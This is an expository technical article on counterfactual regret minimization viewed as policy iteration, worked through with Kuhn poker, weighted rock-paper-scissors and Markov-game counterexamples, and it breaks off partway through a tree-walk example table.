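# Counterfactual regret minimization as policy iteration

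## Games with hidden information and policy iteration for one agent

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is an algorithm that computes near-equilibrium play for games with hidden information, especially poker. The no-limit poker programs Libratus and DeepStack both grew out of it. In each round, CFR works out how well the players' current policies do, then changes those policies. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018) describe it as a policy iteration algorithm in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*. The name comes from a method of the late 1950s for a single agent in an environment that never changes. Judging that description requires precise definitions of both the games and the original, one-agent form of policy iteration.

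### The game tree

A game of this kind can be represented as a tree, where play starts at the root and each branch is a move. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, distinguish decision nodes, where a player moves, from chance nodes, where a random event such as the deal selects the branch with known probabilities. A history, h, is the sequence of moves, including chance moves, from the root to some point in the tree. A terminal history ends the game and determines each player's payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so tracking player 1's is enough.

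The running example is Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn devised in 1950 as a poker small enough to solve completely. In Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* the deck has three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king (J, Q, K). Each player pays an ante of 1 and draws one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 moves first. On each turn a player either passes or bets 1. Two passes in a row end the hand, as do two bets in a row, and the higher card wins. A pass straight after a bet also ends the hand, and the player who passed loses the ante. That leaves five ways for the betting to go:

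| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | +1 with the higher card, −1 with the lower |
| pass | bet | pass | −1 |
| pass | bet | bet | +2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |
| bet | pass | | +1 |
| bet | bet | | +2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |

In poker terms, passing in response to a bet is folding, and betting in response to a bet is calling. With six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, the game has 30 terminal histories.

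QKpb stands for the history in which player 1 holds the queen and player 2 the king, player 1 has passed and player 2 has bet. Player 1 must now act but cannot tell QKpb from QJpb, because they differ only in player 2's card. An information state, s, is the set of all histories that the player to move cannot tell apart (game theorists call it an information set). The information state in this example is Qpb, which gives the acting player's card followed by the betting so far. Kuhn poker has 24 histories where a player must act, grouped into 12 information states of two histories each. Player 1 acts at J, Q, K, Jpb, Qpb and Kpb. Player 2 acts at Jp, Qp and Kp after a pass, and at Jb, Qb and Kb after a bet.

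A policy π, which game theorists call a strategy, gives the probability π(s, a) of each action a at each information state s. Because these probabilities depend only on the information state, a player's policy cannot treat QKpb and QJpb differently, and this is how the model captures hidden information. The uniform policy gives every action at a state the same probability, which is one half in Kuhn poker. For a player i, π_-i is the opponent's policy.

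The reach probability η(h) is the probability that play arrives at the history h. It is the product of the probabilities of all the moves along the way, and it splits into two factors:

η(h) = η_i(h) × η_-i(h)

Here η_i(h) is the product of the probabilities of player i's moves in h, and η_-i(h) is the product of the probabilities of the opponent's and chance's moves. For example, when both players follow the uniform policy, the deal in QKpb has probability 1/6, player 1's pass 1/2 and player 2's bet 1/2, so η(QKpb) = 1/24. The two factors for player 1 are η_1(QKpb) = 1/2 and η_-1(QKpb) = 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12.

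Srinivasan and colleagues also assume perfect recall: players remember everything they have seen and done. All the histories in an information state then contain the same earlier moves by the player who acts there, so η_i(h) is the same for every history in s and can be written η_i(s). The factor η_-i(h) can differ between these histories. At Qpb it depends on how often player 2 bets with a jack and how often with a king, and player 1 has only that difference to use in guessing the hidden card.

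### Best responses and the equilibria of Kuhn poker

A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy. Suppose player 2 chooses each action with probability 1/2. With a jack, player 1 should bet, which wins 1 half the time and loses 2 half the time, for an average of −1/2. Passing and then folding loses 1. With a queen, player 1 earns 1/2 on average by betting and 0 by passing. With a king, player 1 earns 3/2 on average either way. Each card is equally likely, so the best response earns an average of (−1/2 + 1/2 + 3/2)/3 = 1/2 a hand.

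If player 1 had kept the uniform policy, its average payoff would have been 1/8. The showdowns cancel over the six deals, leaving a gain of 1 when player 2 folds (probability 1/4) and a loss of 1 when player 1 folds (probability 1/8). So player 1 gains 3/8 by switching. Against a uniform player 1, player 2's best response is worth 5/12, compared with −1/8 for the uniform policy, a gain of 13/24.

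Exploitability is the sum of the two gains, here 3/8 + 13/24 = 11/12. Srinivasan and colleagues call this sum NashConv, and some papers halve it. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by switching, which happens exactly when exploitability is zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also guarantees its player at least the value of the game on average against any opponent.

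Kuhn found all the equilibria of the three-card game by first throwing out moves that cannot help. Nobody should call with a jack or fold a king. Once those moves are gone, player 1 may as well pass a queen at the start, and player 2 may as well pass a queen after a pass, because the only opponents who would answer a bet hold the king. Five probabilities remain open, three for player 1 and two for player 2, and the solution is as follows:

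| Player 1 at | Probability of betting | Player 2 at | Probability of betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | α | Jp | 1/3 |
| Q | 0 | Qp | 0 |
| K | 3α | Kp | 1 |
| Jpb | 0 | Jb | 0 |
| Qpb | α + 1/3 | Qb | 1/3 |
| Kpb | 1 | Kb | 1 |

Player 1 may choose any α from 0 to 1/3, while player 2 has just this one equilibrium policy. Kuhn first wrote the solution as mixtures of complete plans for the hand. Player 1 has 27 such plans and player 2 has 64, and in this form player 1 has twelve basic optimal mixtures. When Kuhn instead described play by the probabilities at each decision, the twelve mixtures reduced to the single line of policies in the table, one for each α.

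The probabilities of 1/3 make the opponent indifferent between two actions. When player 2 bets every king and bluffs with one jack in three, player 1 at Qpb faces a king three times out of four. Calling then earns 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1, the same as folding. If player 2 bluffed more often, player 1 would do better to always call, and if less often, to always fold. Player 2 also calls with the queen one time in three, which makes player 1 indifferent between bluffing and passing with the jack. The bluff breaks even against a queen and loses 2 to a king, for an average of −1, the same as passing and then folding to a bet. Player 1 bets three kings for every jack, so player 2 does equally well by calling or folding with the queen.

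The value of the game follows from a walk through the six deals. Take α = 0, so that player 1 always passes first and calls with one queen in three. The average payoffs to player 1 are:

- JQ: −1
- JK: −1
- QJ: +2/3
- QK: −4/3
- KJ: +4/3
- KQ: +1

For QJ, player 2 passes two times in three and player 1 wins 1. In the remaining third player 2 bluffs, and player 1 calls a third of the time to win 2 and otherwise folds to lose 1, which averages 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0. The average results for the six deals add up to −1/3, so at equilibrium player 1 loses 1/18, or about 0.056, a hand. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to having to take the initiative.

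### Policy iteration for one agent

If player 2's policy never changes, player 1 has a much simpler kind of task. Player 2's replies are random events with set probabilities, like the deal, so player 1 is a single agent in a fixed environment. The standard model for such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions in each state, and a probability p(s′, r | s, a) that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ with reward r. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

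Policy iteration grew out of a practical problem of this type. Howard (2002) recalls working on catalog mailings for the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company, with about 50 states, one transition a season, and the profit less the cost of the catalogs as the reward. The first solution came from value iteration, which repeatedly sweeps through the states to improve estimates of their values. That solution predicted that profitability would rise by a few percent, worth several million dollars a year. Howard suspected that one could go directly to the best policy, worked on the idea for about six months, and published the result in a book in 1960. Richard Bellman had described a similar iteration over policies in 1957, but Howard had not known of it.

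The modern textbook account is Sutton and Barto's *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of their book on reinforcement learning. It starts from two functions. The value v_π(s) is the expected sum of rewards from state s onwards under the policy π. The q-value q_π(s, a) is the expected sum when the agent takes action a in s first and follows π afterwards. Each determines the other:

v_π(s) = Σ_a π(s, a) q_π(s, a)

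q_π(s, a) = Σ_{s′, r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r + v_π(s′)]

States where the task has ended have value 0. Sutton and Barto also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which is unnecessary in a game that ends after a few moves.

Policy evaluation computes v_π and q_π for the current policy by solving linear equations, one for each state. If the agent can never return to an earlier state, as in a card game, one can solve them backwards from the last decisions. Policy improvement, the greedy step, then builds a new policy π′ that takes an action with the highest q_π(s, a) in every state. Policy iteration alternates evaluation and improvement until the policy stops changing.

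Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Player 1 holds the king in Kuhn poker. Player 2 follows a fixed and rather poor policy: with either card, bet half the time after a pass and always fold to a bet. Player 1 has two states, K and Kpb. Betting at K wins 1 at once. Passing at K leads half the time to a showdown that wins 1, and half the time to Kpb, where a fold costs 1 and a call wins 2. Starting from the uniform policy, the rounds go like this:

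| Current policy | v(Kpb) | q(K, pass) | q(K, bet) | v(K) | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 7/8 | bet at K, bet at Kpb |
| bet at K, bet at Kpb | 2 | 3/2 | 1 | 1 | pass at K, bet at Kpb |
| pass at K, bet at Kpb | 2 | 3/2 | 1 | 3/2 | no change |

In the first row, passing at K looks worse than betting only because the uniform policy folds the king half the time at Kpb. The first greedy step stops the folding at Kpb but, because it uses the old values, also switches to betting at K. The second evaluation uses the improved play at Kpb and gives passing at K a value of 3/2, so the next greedy step passes there to trap the opponent. The middle policy always bets at K and so never reaches Kpb, but evaluation must still compute the value there, or the agent would never discover that passing is better.

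### Why the greedy step cannot hurt, and why the process ends

The values v(K) in the table rise from 7/8 to 1 to 3/2, and v(Kpb) never falls. This holds in general, by the policy improvement theorem. Let π and π′ be two policies, with π′ deterministic for simplicity, so that π′(s) is the action it takes in s. Suppose that in every state

q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ v_π(s).

Then v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) in every state, with strict inequality wherever the assumed inequality is strict. Sutton and Barto note that the theorem also holds for policies that randomise. A greedy policy always meets the condition, because v_π(s) is the average of the q-values in s under π, and the highest q-value is at least as large as that average.

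The proof swaps one move at a time. Write r₁, r₂, … for the successive rewards, s₁, s₂, … for the states that follow s, and E_π′ for the average when the agent's moves come from π′. Then

v_π(s) ≤ q_π(s, π′(s)) = E_π′[r₁ + v_π(s₁)]

≤ E_π′[r₁ + q_π(s₁, π′(s₁))] = E_π′[r₁ + r₂ + v_π(s₂)]

≤ … ≤ E_π′[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] = v_π′(s).

The first line compares following π throughout with taking one move from π′ and then switching back to π. By assumption, the second is at least as good. The next line applies the same assumption at s₁. Each repetition delays the switch back to π by one move, until the agent follows π′ for the whole task. Every line uses the same transition probabilities p, since the new policy is used in the same environment that the q-values describe.

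Policy iteration reaches an optimal policy after finitely many steps. If a greedy step brings no gain in any state, then v_π(s) equals the highest q_π(s, a) in every state. This is the Bellman optimality equation, which only the values of an optimal policy satisfy. Otherwise, the step raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so no earlier policy can recur. From the first greedy step on, every policy is deterministic, and a problem with n states and k actions in each has only kⁿ deterministic policies, so these gains must end. A program also needs a rule for ties, such as keeping the old action when it is among the best, or it may switch forever between equally good policies.

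Policy iteration usually visits far fewer policies than the bound kⁿ allows. The king example has four deterministic policies, and policy iteration visited two. Sutton and Barto work through a larger example, in which a car rental firm has two locations that hold up to 20 cars each, and a manager can move up to five cars between them overnight. The problem has 441 states with up to 11 actions each, so the number of possible policies has hundreds of digits. Policy iteration started from the policy of never moving a car and reached the optimum after four improvements.

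### Generalized policy iteration

Neither evaluation nor improvement has to run to completion in each cycle. Value iteration, Howard's first method for the catalogs, makes a single sweep of evaluation before each greedy choice. Other schemes update one state at a time in any convenient order. The improvement step can also be partial, shifting the policy only some of the way towards the actions with the highest values.

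Sutton and Barto use the term generalized policy iteration for any scheme in which evaluation and improvement interact, however finely the two alternate and however incomplete each one is. Evaluation moves the values towards those of the current policy. Improvement makes the policy greedier with respect to the current values, which usually puts the values out of date again. If both ever stop making changes, the values are correct for the policy and the policy is greedy for the values, so the Bellman optimality equation holds and the policy is optimal. There are proofs of convergence for the classical methods with a known, fixed environment, but none for some other forms of generalized policy iteration.

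## Why greedy policy iteration fails between two players

The policy improvement theorem requires the environment to stay fixed while the agent's policy changes. This condition fails when two players improve at the same time, because each player's q-values are computed against the opponent's old policy, and the opponent has changed by the time the new policy is used.

### Best responses that chase each other

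Take rock-paper-scissors with one change: rock beating scissors pays 2, while the other wins still pay 1. The loser pays the winner, and a draw pays nothing. The payoffs to player 1 are:

| Player 1 | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −2 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose both players start by always playing rock. Evaluation gives each player a q-value of 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −2 for scissors, so the greedy step moves both to paper. Each switched to earn 1, but because both switched, each earns 0. The next step moves both to scissors, the one after that moves both back to rock, and the cycle repeats forever. Exploitability is 2 when both play rock or both play paper, and 4 when both play scissors.

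Updating one player at a time does not help. If player 1 switches first, the pair passes through paper–rock, paper–scissors, rock–scissors, rock–paper, scissors–paper and scissors–rock, then returns to paper–rock.

In both versions each player uses the three actions equally often, so the average policy is uniform over any number of complete cycles. The equilibrium plays rock with probability 1/4, paper with 1/2 and scissors with 1/4. Against that mixture rock earns −1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 0, and paper and scissors also earn 0, so no reply gains anything. Against the uniform policy, rock earns (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3. A pair of uniform policies therefore has an exploitability of 2/3, and more cycles do not reduce it, so averaging alone does not make greedy steps reach the equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the average would equal the equilibrium, but only because that equilibrium is uniform.

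In fictitious play, each player computes a best response to the opponent's average policy so far, rather than to the latest policy. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the documentation of a software library for games, describes this method. If the players start from rock, paper remains the best response until the average contains three times as much paper as rock. How long the players stay with an action therefore depends on the payoffs, unlike in the plain cycle. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies converge to an equilibrium.

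### Policy iteration in Markov games

Researchers encountered the same difficulty decades ago in Markov games. A Markov game is a Markov decision process with two players, who both see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The two actions together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The methods below are for zero-sum Markov games with a discount factor γ below 1.

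If the values of all the states are known, each state becomes a small matrix game like the table above. Each entry is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The greedy step solves this matrix game, which gives both players a new and possibly random choice in that state. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that value iteration also works with two players. Repeatedly replacing each state's value with the value of its matrix game makes the values converge to those of the equilibrium.

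Policy iteration was harder to extend to two players. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp published a convergent version in 1966. Its evaluation step fixes only player 1's new policy and computes its value against a best response. This worst-case value never falls from one round to the next. However, finding the best response requires solving a whole Markov decision process in every round, whereas evaluating a single agent's policy only requires solving a set of linear equations.

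In 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a cheaper method, now often called naive policy iteration. It evaluates the two new policies against each other, which again takes only linear equations. They proved that it converges under restrictive conditions, and in 1978 Van der Wal found a game in which it does not. Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games*, work through that game in numbers. With their signs reversed, so that player 1 maximises, the payoffs to player 1 in its only live state are:

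| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 3, play continues | 6, play ends with probability 2/3 |
| Player 1: bottom | 2, play continues | 1, play continues |

The players start with top and left. With a discount factor of 3/4, repeating this pair forever is worth 3/(1 − 3/4) = 12 to player 1. If continuing is worth 12, the matrix game has entries 12 and 9 in the top row and 11 and 10 in the bottom row. Its equilibrium is bottom and right, since player 1 would get 9 instead of 10 by switching to top, and player 2 would lose 11 instead of 10 by switching to left.

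But playing bottom and right forever is worth only 4. With 4 as the value of continuing, the entries become 6 and 7 in the top row and 5 and 4 in the bottom row. The equilibrium is top and left again, so the value keeps alternating between 12 and 4. The true value is 8, which the players reach with top and right.

Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, trace the failure to one line of the single-agent proof. A single agent's greedy step only maximises, so the greedy value of a state cannot be lower than its current value. In a game, the step maximises for one player and minimises for the other, so the greedy value can be higher or lower than the current value. Here the greedy value is 10 when the current value is 12, and 6 when the current value is 4.

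Hoffman and Karp's evaluation avoids this failure in this game. Against a best response, bottom is worth 4 and top is worth 8. If player 1 starts at bottom, the greedy step moves to top, the next evaluation gives 8, and the next greedy step leaves the policy unchanged.

Winnicki and Srikant's own repair keeps the cheap evaluation and adds lookahead. Before each greedy step, their algorithm applies Shapley's update k times to the current values. It then evaluates the new pair of policies with m sweeps. They prove that the values converge to the equilibrium values at a geometric rate if

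γᵏ × [1 + 2(1 + γᵐ)/(1 − γ)] < 1.

The proof shows that, with enough lookahead, every round is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance to the equilibrium values by at least a fixed factor. It does not rely on steady improvement. Two updates are enough in Van der Wal's game. They change 12 to 10 and then 8.5, or 4 to 6 and then 7.5, and the greedy step then finds top and right in either case. The general condition is stricter and, with full evaluation, requires 8 updates at γ = 3/4 and 528 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee takes much more computation when γ is close to 1.

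Filar and Tolwinski (1991) attempted another repair. They observed that naive policy iteration amounts to Newton's method, applied to the gap between the current values and the values after one Shapley update. They shortened its steps to make the squared gap fall every time, and published a proof of convergence. Later researchers found a hole in the proof but suspected that the method worked anyway. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, prove that it does not. Their counterexample has three states, and one player has only a single action in each. At the starting point the squared gap has a kink, and no step in the chosen direction lowers it, however short, so the search for a step length never ends.

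The same paper gives a method that does converge. It takes the naive step, then measures the largest gap in any state. If the step has not reduced this gap enough, the algorithm either repairs the new values with a few Shapley updates or discards them and makes one Shapley update to the old values. Badger and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks by at least the factor γ in every round, up to the numerical tolerance used in solving the matrix games. The method therefore gets as close to equilibrium as that tolerance allows, with worst-case computation no greater than value iteration's. On large Markov games its median running time was 2.3 seconds, against 253 for value iteration. Naive policy iteration was just as fast there, but it got stuck in a cycle on some inventory problems.

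### Hidden information and the loss of fixed values

All these methods rely on both players seeing the state in a Markov game, which lets a single number for each state sum up the rest of the game. The methods can then bootstrap, or compute the value of one state from the stored value of the next without playing to the end. Lanctot and colleagues note that such dynamic programming sometimes solves games with simultaneous moves, but does not in general solve games with hidden information.

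Suppose two players play the weighted rock-paper-scissors in turns. Player 1 writes down an action and covers it, and player 2 then chooses without looking. Suppose also that player 1 has stored the equilibrium value of the position after each action. Player 2's equilibrium policy makes all three values 0. Every policy is then greedy with respect to them, including always rock, so player 1 can't use them to find the equilibrium mixture of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

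*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin et al., 2020) makes this argument with slightly different payoffs. It concludes that an action's value may depend on how likely the player is to choose it. Rock is worth 0 as long as player 1 plays it a quarter of the time. If player 1 always played it, player 2 would answer with paper and rock would be worth −1.

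The value of the whole game is unique, but *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) uses rock-paper-scissors to show that the values of individual information states can differ between optimal policies. In the weighted game, if player 1 uses the equilibrium mixture, every reply by player 2 earns 0 and is therefore optimal. If player 2 replies with the equilibrium mixture, player 1's three choices are worth 0 each. If player 2 always replies with rock, they are worth 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −2 for scissors.

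Kuhn poker has the same problem at two information states that depend on each other. We fix the rest of both strategies at the equilibrium with α = 0, where player 1 always passes first, and leave open whether player 1 calls at Qpb and whether player 2 bluffs at Jp.

- At Qpb, folding earns −1. Calling earns 0 if player 2 always bluffs with the jack and −2 if player 2 never does.
- At Jp, passing earns −1. Bluffing earns −1/2 if player 1 always folds the queen and −2 if player 1 always calls with it.

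The best action in each state depends on the other player's policy. If player 1 calls and player 2 bluffs, greedy steps make player 2 stop bluffing, then player 1 stop calling, then player 2 bluff again, and finally player 1 call again, which restarts the cycle. Over one cycle, player 1 calls half the time and player 2 bluffs half the time, although the equilibrium probability is 1/3 for both. Against an opponent who bluffs half the time, always calling earns −2/3, while folding earns −1.

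*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) points out that a player's best strategy at a decision point depends on the player's beliefs about the hidden state and on everyone's strategies beyond that point. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that information states therefore generally lack the Markov property. The best policy at one information state depends on the policies at others, so learning algorithms cannot pass values recursively from one to the next. The king example of policy iteration did pass a value back from Kpb to K, but only because player 2's policy was fixed, and that value is out of date once the policy changes.

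One solution is to enlarge the state. Brown and colleagues define a public belief state, which combines what everyone has seen with the probabilities of each player's possible private cards, given both players' policies. Every public belief state in a two-player zero-sum game has a unique value. But the state space is continuous and has many dimensions. Even if each player holds only one of 52 cards, a public belief state includes 104 probabilities.

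### CFR's loop and its description as policy iteration

CFR keeps the ordinary information states and gives up stored values instead. In every round it walks through the whole game tree to the terminal histories and computes all the values afresh. The pseudocode of Srinivasan and colleagues starts both players from the uniform policy and repeats four operations:

1. Evaluate the current policies. For every action at every information state, compute the counterfactual value, which weights payoffs by the probability that chance and the opponent bring play there.
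2. Add up regrets. Subtract the value of the current policy at that information state from the value of each action, and add the difference to a running total.
3. Regret-match. Make the next policy choose actions in proportion to their positive totals.
4. Average. Add the current policy to a second running total, weighted by the player's own reach probability.

CFR accumulates regrets over all rounds, so each new policy responds to everything the opponent has done so far, whereas a greedy step responds only to the opponent's latest policy. After the last round, CFR returns the average policy, which converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

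Srinivasan and colleagues described this loop as policy iteration in two appendices to their 2018 paper. They identify the tree walk with policy evaluation and regret matching with policy improvement, and classify the whole as generalized policy iteration. Lanctot and colleagues also called CFR "a policy iteration algorithm" a year later, but the two papers share several authors, so this is hardly independent support. Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020), from a different laboratory, call CFR "an iterative policy improvement algorithm" in *DREAM*, a paper on a neural version of it.

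Srinivasan and colleagues put the word "improvement" in quotation marks. The main difference they name from the classical method is that the step from one policy to the next is not necessarily a contraction on any distance to an optimal policy. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, if both players start from the uniform policy, rock is the only action with positive regret. The first regret-matching step therefore moves both players to always playing rock, and exploitability rises from 2/3 to 2. The average policy does converge, so they interpret the update as improving the average policy "in some sense". In their pseudocode, the line that adds the current policy to the running total has the comment "policy improvement on average policy".

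## Policy evaluation: counterfactual values

Each round of CFR begins by evaluating the players' current policies using counterfactual values. A counterfactual value differs from a q-value only in how it weights the histories that a player cannot tell apart. This weighting lets CFR keep learning about parts of the game that a player's own current policy avoids.

### Weighting the histories in an information state

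Fix both players' policies, and let i be the player who acts at information state s. For each history h in s, let q(h, a) be player i's expected payoff if player i takes action a at h and both players follow their policies from then on. Player i cannot compute this number during a hand, because h includes the opponent's hidden card, but a program that stores the whole game tree can.

Player i's policy has to treat all the histories in s alike, so each action needs one value that combines the numbers q(h, a). The counterfactual value adds them up, weighting each by η_-i(h), the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves that lead to h:

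qᶜ(s, a) = Σ_{h in s} η_-i(h) q(h, a)

The counterfactual value of the state is the average over the actions under the current policy:

vᶜ(s) = Σ_a π(s, a) qᶜ(s, a)

"Counterfactual" refers to player i's own earlier moves. As Neller and Lanctot explain, the calculation treats player i as having deliberately played to reach s, so those moves get probability 1, however unlikely they are under the actual policy.

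Suppose player 1 holds a jack in Kuhn poker and both players follow the uniform policy. The state J contains the histories JQ and JK, each with η_-1 = 1/6. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds or calls with equal probability. Player 1 wins 1 after a fold and loses 2 after a call, so q(h, bet) is −1/2 in both histories. The counterfactual value of betting is 1/6 × (−1/2) + 1/6 × (−1/2) = −1/6. If player 1 passes, player 2 also passes half the time, and player 1 loses 1 at the showdown. Otherwise player 2 bets, and player 1 folds or calls with equal probability, losing 3/2 on average. So q(h, pass) is −1/2 − 3/4 = −5/4 in both histories, and the counterfactual value of passing is 2 × 1/6 × (−5/4) = −5/12.

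### The counterfactual value as a scaled q-value

The q-value q(s, a) is the expected payoff of action a given that play has reached s. Srinivasan and colleagues use Bayes' rule and perfect recall to derive the relation between q-values and counterfactual values.

First, s cannot occur twice in one play of the game, since a player with perfect recall would have seen more by the second time. Exactly one history in s is therefore the true one when play gets there, and the q-value is an average over the possible histories:

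q(s, a) = Σ_{h in s} Pr(h | s) q(h, a)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of h given s is the reach probability of h divided by that of all the histories in s together. Splitting each reach probability into the player's own part and the rest gives

Pr(h | s) = η_i(h) η_-i(h) / Σ_{h′ in s} η_i(h′) η_-i(h′)

Perfect recall makes η_i the same in every term, so it cancels:

Pr(h | s) = η_-i(h) / Σ_{h′ in s} η_-i(h′)

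So a player's own policy tells them nothing about the opponent's hidden card, and only chance and the opponent's policy matter for the guess. Putting this back into the q-value gives

q(s, a) = Σ_{h in s} η_-i(h) q(h, a) / Σ_{h′ in s} η_-i(h′)

The numerator is the counterfactual value. With η_-i(s) for the sum in the denominator, the result is

qᶜ(s, a) = η_-i(s) × q(s, a)

and likewise vᶜ(s) = η_-i(s) × v(s). The factor η_-i(s) is the probability that play would reach s if player i did everything possible to get there. In a deterministic environment with a single agent it equals 1, and the two kinds of value coincide. In a card game it is often tiny. In Texas hold'em a player has one of 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, so the factor is already 1/1,326 at the first decision.

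In the equilibrium of Kuhn poker, player 2 bets every king and one jack in three after a pass. At Qpb, the weight η_-1 is therefore 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18 for the jack and 1/6 for the king, which add up to 2/9. Calling has a counterfactual value of 1/18 × 2 − 1/6 × 2 = −2/9, and folding has 2/9 × (−1) = −2/9. Dividing both by 2/9 gives the q-values of −1 found earlier.

Within one information state and one round, the factor η_-i(s) is the same for every action, so counterfactual values and q-values rank the actions identically, and a greedy step would choose the same action from either. The factor matters because CFR adds up its regrets over many rounds, and η_-i(s) changes as the opponent's policy changes. Rounds in which the opponent is more likely to allow play to reach s therefore get more weight in the sum.

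*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007), which introduced CFR, defines a "counterfactual utility" that is already divided by η_-i(s), so it equals the q-value. The paper multiplies by η_-i(s) later, when computing regrets, which gives the same regrets as including the weight in the value. Later papers include the weight in the value itself. For example, *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) defines counterfactual values as weighted by the opponents' reach only and "not normalized".

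*Easy as ABCs* (D'Amico-Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which combines CFR with a single-agent learning method, gives the counterfactual value as the ordinary value divided by η_-i(s), but its own definitions imply that the two should be multiplied. In the jack example, v(J) is −7/8 and η_-1(J) is 1/3, so vᶜ(J) should be −7/24. The printed formula gives −21/8, although player 1 can lose at most 2 in a hand.

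### Trajectory q-values

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, compare both quantities with a third, the trajectory q-value. It weights each q(h, a) by the full reach probability η(h), including player i's own part:

| Quantity | Weight on q(h, a) | Relation to the counterfactual value |
|---|---|---|
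| q-value | η_-i(h) / η_-i(s) | qᶜ(s, a) / η_-i(s) |
| Counterfactual value | η_-i(h) | qᶜ(s, a) |
| Trajectory q-value | η(h) = η_i(s) η_-i(h) | η_i(s) × qᶜ(s, a) |

The table below gives the three quantities for player 1 in Kuhn poker when both players use the uniform policy. Each cell lists the value of passing first and the value of betting second. At Jpb, Qpb and Kpb, passing means folding and betting means calling.

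| State | η_1(s) | η_-1(s) | q-value | Counterfactual value | Trajectory q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 1/3 | −5/4; −1/2 | −5/12; −1/6 | −5/12; −1/6 |
| Q | 1 | 1/3 | −1/4; 1/2 | −1/12; 1/6 | −1/12; 1/6 |
| K | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4; 3/2 | 1/4; 1/2 | 1/4; 1/2 |
| Jpb | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1; −2 | −1/6; −1/3 | −1/12; −1/6 |
| Qpb | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1; 0 | −1/6; 0 | −1/12; 0 |
| Kpb | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1; 2 | −1/6; 1/3 | −1/12; 1/6 |

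At the first decision, player 1 has not yet acted, so η_1 is 1 and the last two columns agree. At the second decision, player 1 has passed with probability 1/2, which halves the trajectory q-values.

Counterfactual values are values of the current policy, including its mistakes. As in the king example of policy iteration, folding at Kpb makes passing the king look worse than betting.

Trajectory q-values are the easiest of the three to estimate from actual play, because play reaches s with the same probability η(s) that appears in their weights. Converting this estimate to a counterfactual value requires dividing by η_i(s). Liu and colleagues point out that η_i(s) can be extremely small, which makes the result very noisy.

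They also prove that a different algorithm, which adds a penalty term to the game, approaches an equilibrium of the modified game whichever of the three quantities it uses. The proof requires the factor that converts a quantity into a counterfactual value to stay within fixed bounds and change slowly from round to round. They ensure this by giving every action a minimum probability and by using smaller steps at earlier decisions than at later ones. CFR does neither, and after its first update in Kuhn poker, player 1's probability of passing at the first move falls from 1/2 to 0, so the factor 1/η_1(s) at the second decision goes from 2 to infinity.

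### The tree walk

A program could compute each counterfactual value separately from the definition, but it would walk through the same branches many times. CFR gets all of them for both players from a single recursive walk. The program starts at the root with the current policies and three running probabilities, all equal to 1: one for player 1's moves, one for player 2's and one for chance. It then does the following at each history h:

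1. If h is terminal, return the payoffs of both players.
2. If chance moves at h, visit every outcome, multiplying chance's running probability by the probability of that outcome. Return the average of the payoffs that come back, weighted by the same probabilities.
3. If player i acts at h, visit ha, the history that follows action a, for every action a, multiplying player i's running probability by π(s, a).
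4. When the payoffs for an action come back, multiply player i's payoff by η_-i(h), the product of the other two running probabilities. Add the result to the stored total for that action at s.
5. Return the average of the actions' payoffs, weighted by π(s, a).

Probabilities therefore pass down the tree and payoffs pass back up. These payoffs are the expected results from h onwards, unweighted by how likely h is. The program applies this weight only in step 4, when it stores a value.

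The deal in which player 1 holds the queen and player 2 holds the king illustrates each step. This deal has probability 1/6, and both players follow the uniform policy. The deepest decision comes first because the walk must finish everything below a history before it can finish that history. Payoffs are given for the player who acts.

| History | Player who acts | η_-i(h) | Payoff that comes back: pass; bet | Added to the stored totals |
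|---|---|---|---|---|
| QKpb | 1 | 1/12 | −1; −2 | Qpb: −1/12; −1/6 |
| QKp | 2 | 1/12 | 1; 3/2 | Kp: 1/12; 1/8 |
| QKb | 2 | 1/12 | −1; 2 | Kb: −1/12; 1/6 |
| QK | 1 | 1/6 | −5/4; −1/2 | Q: −5/24; −1/12 |

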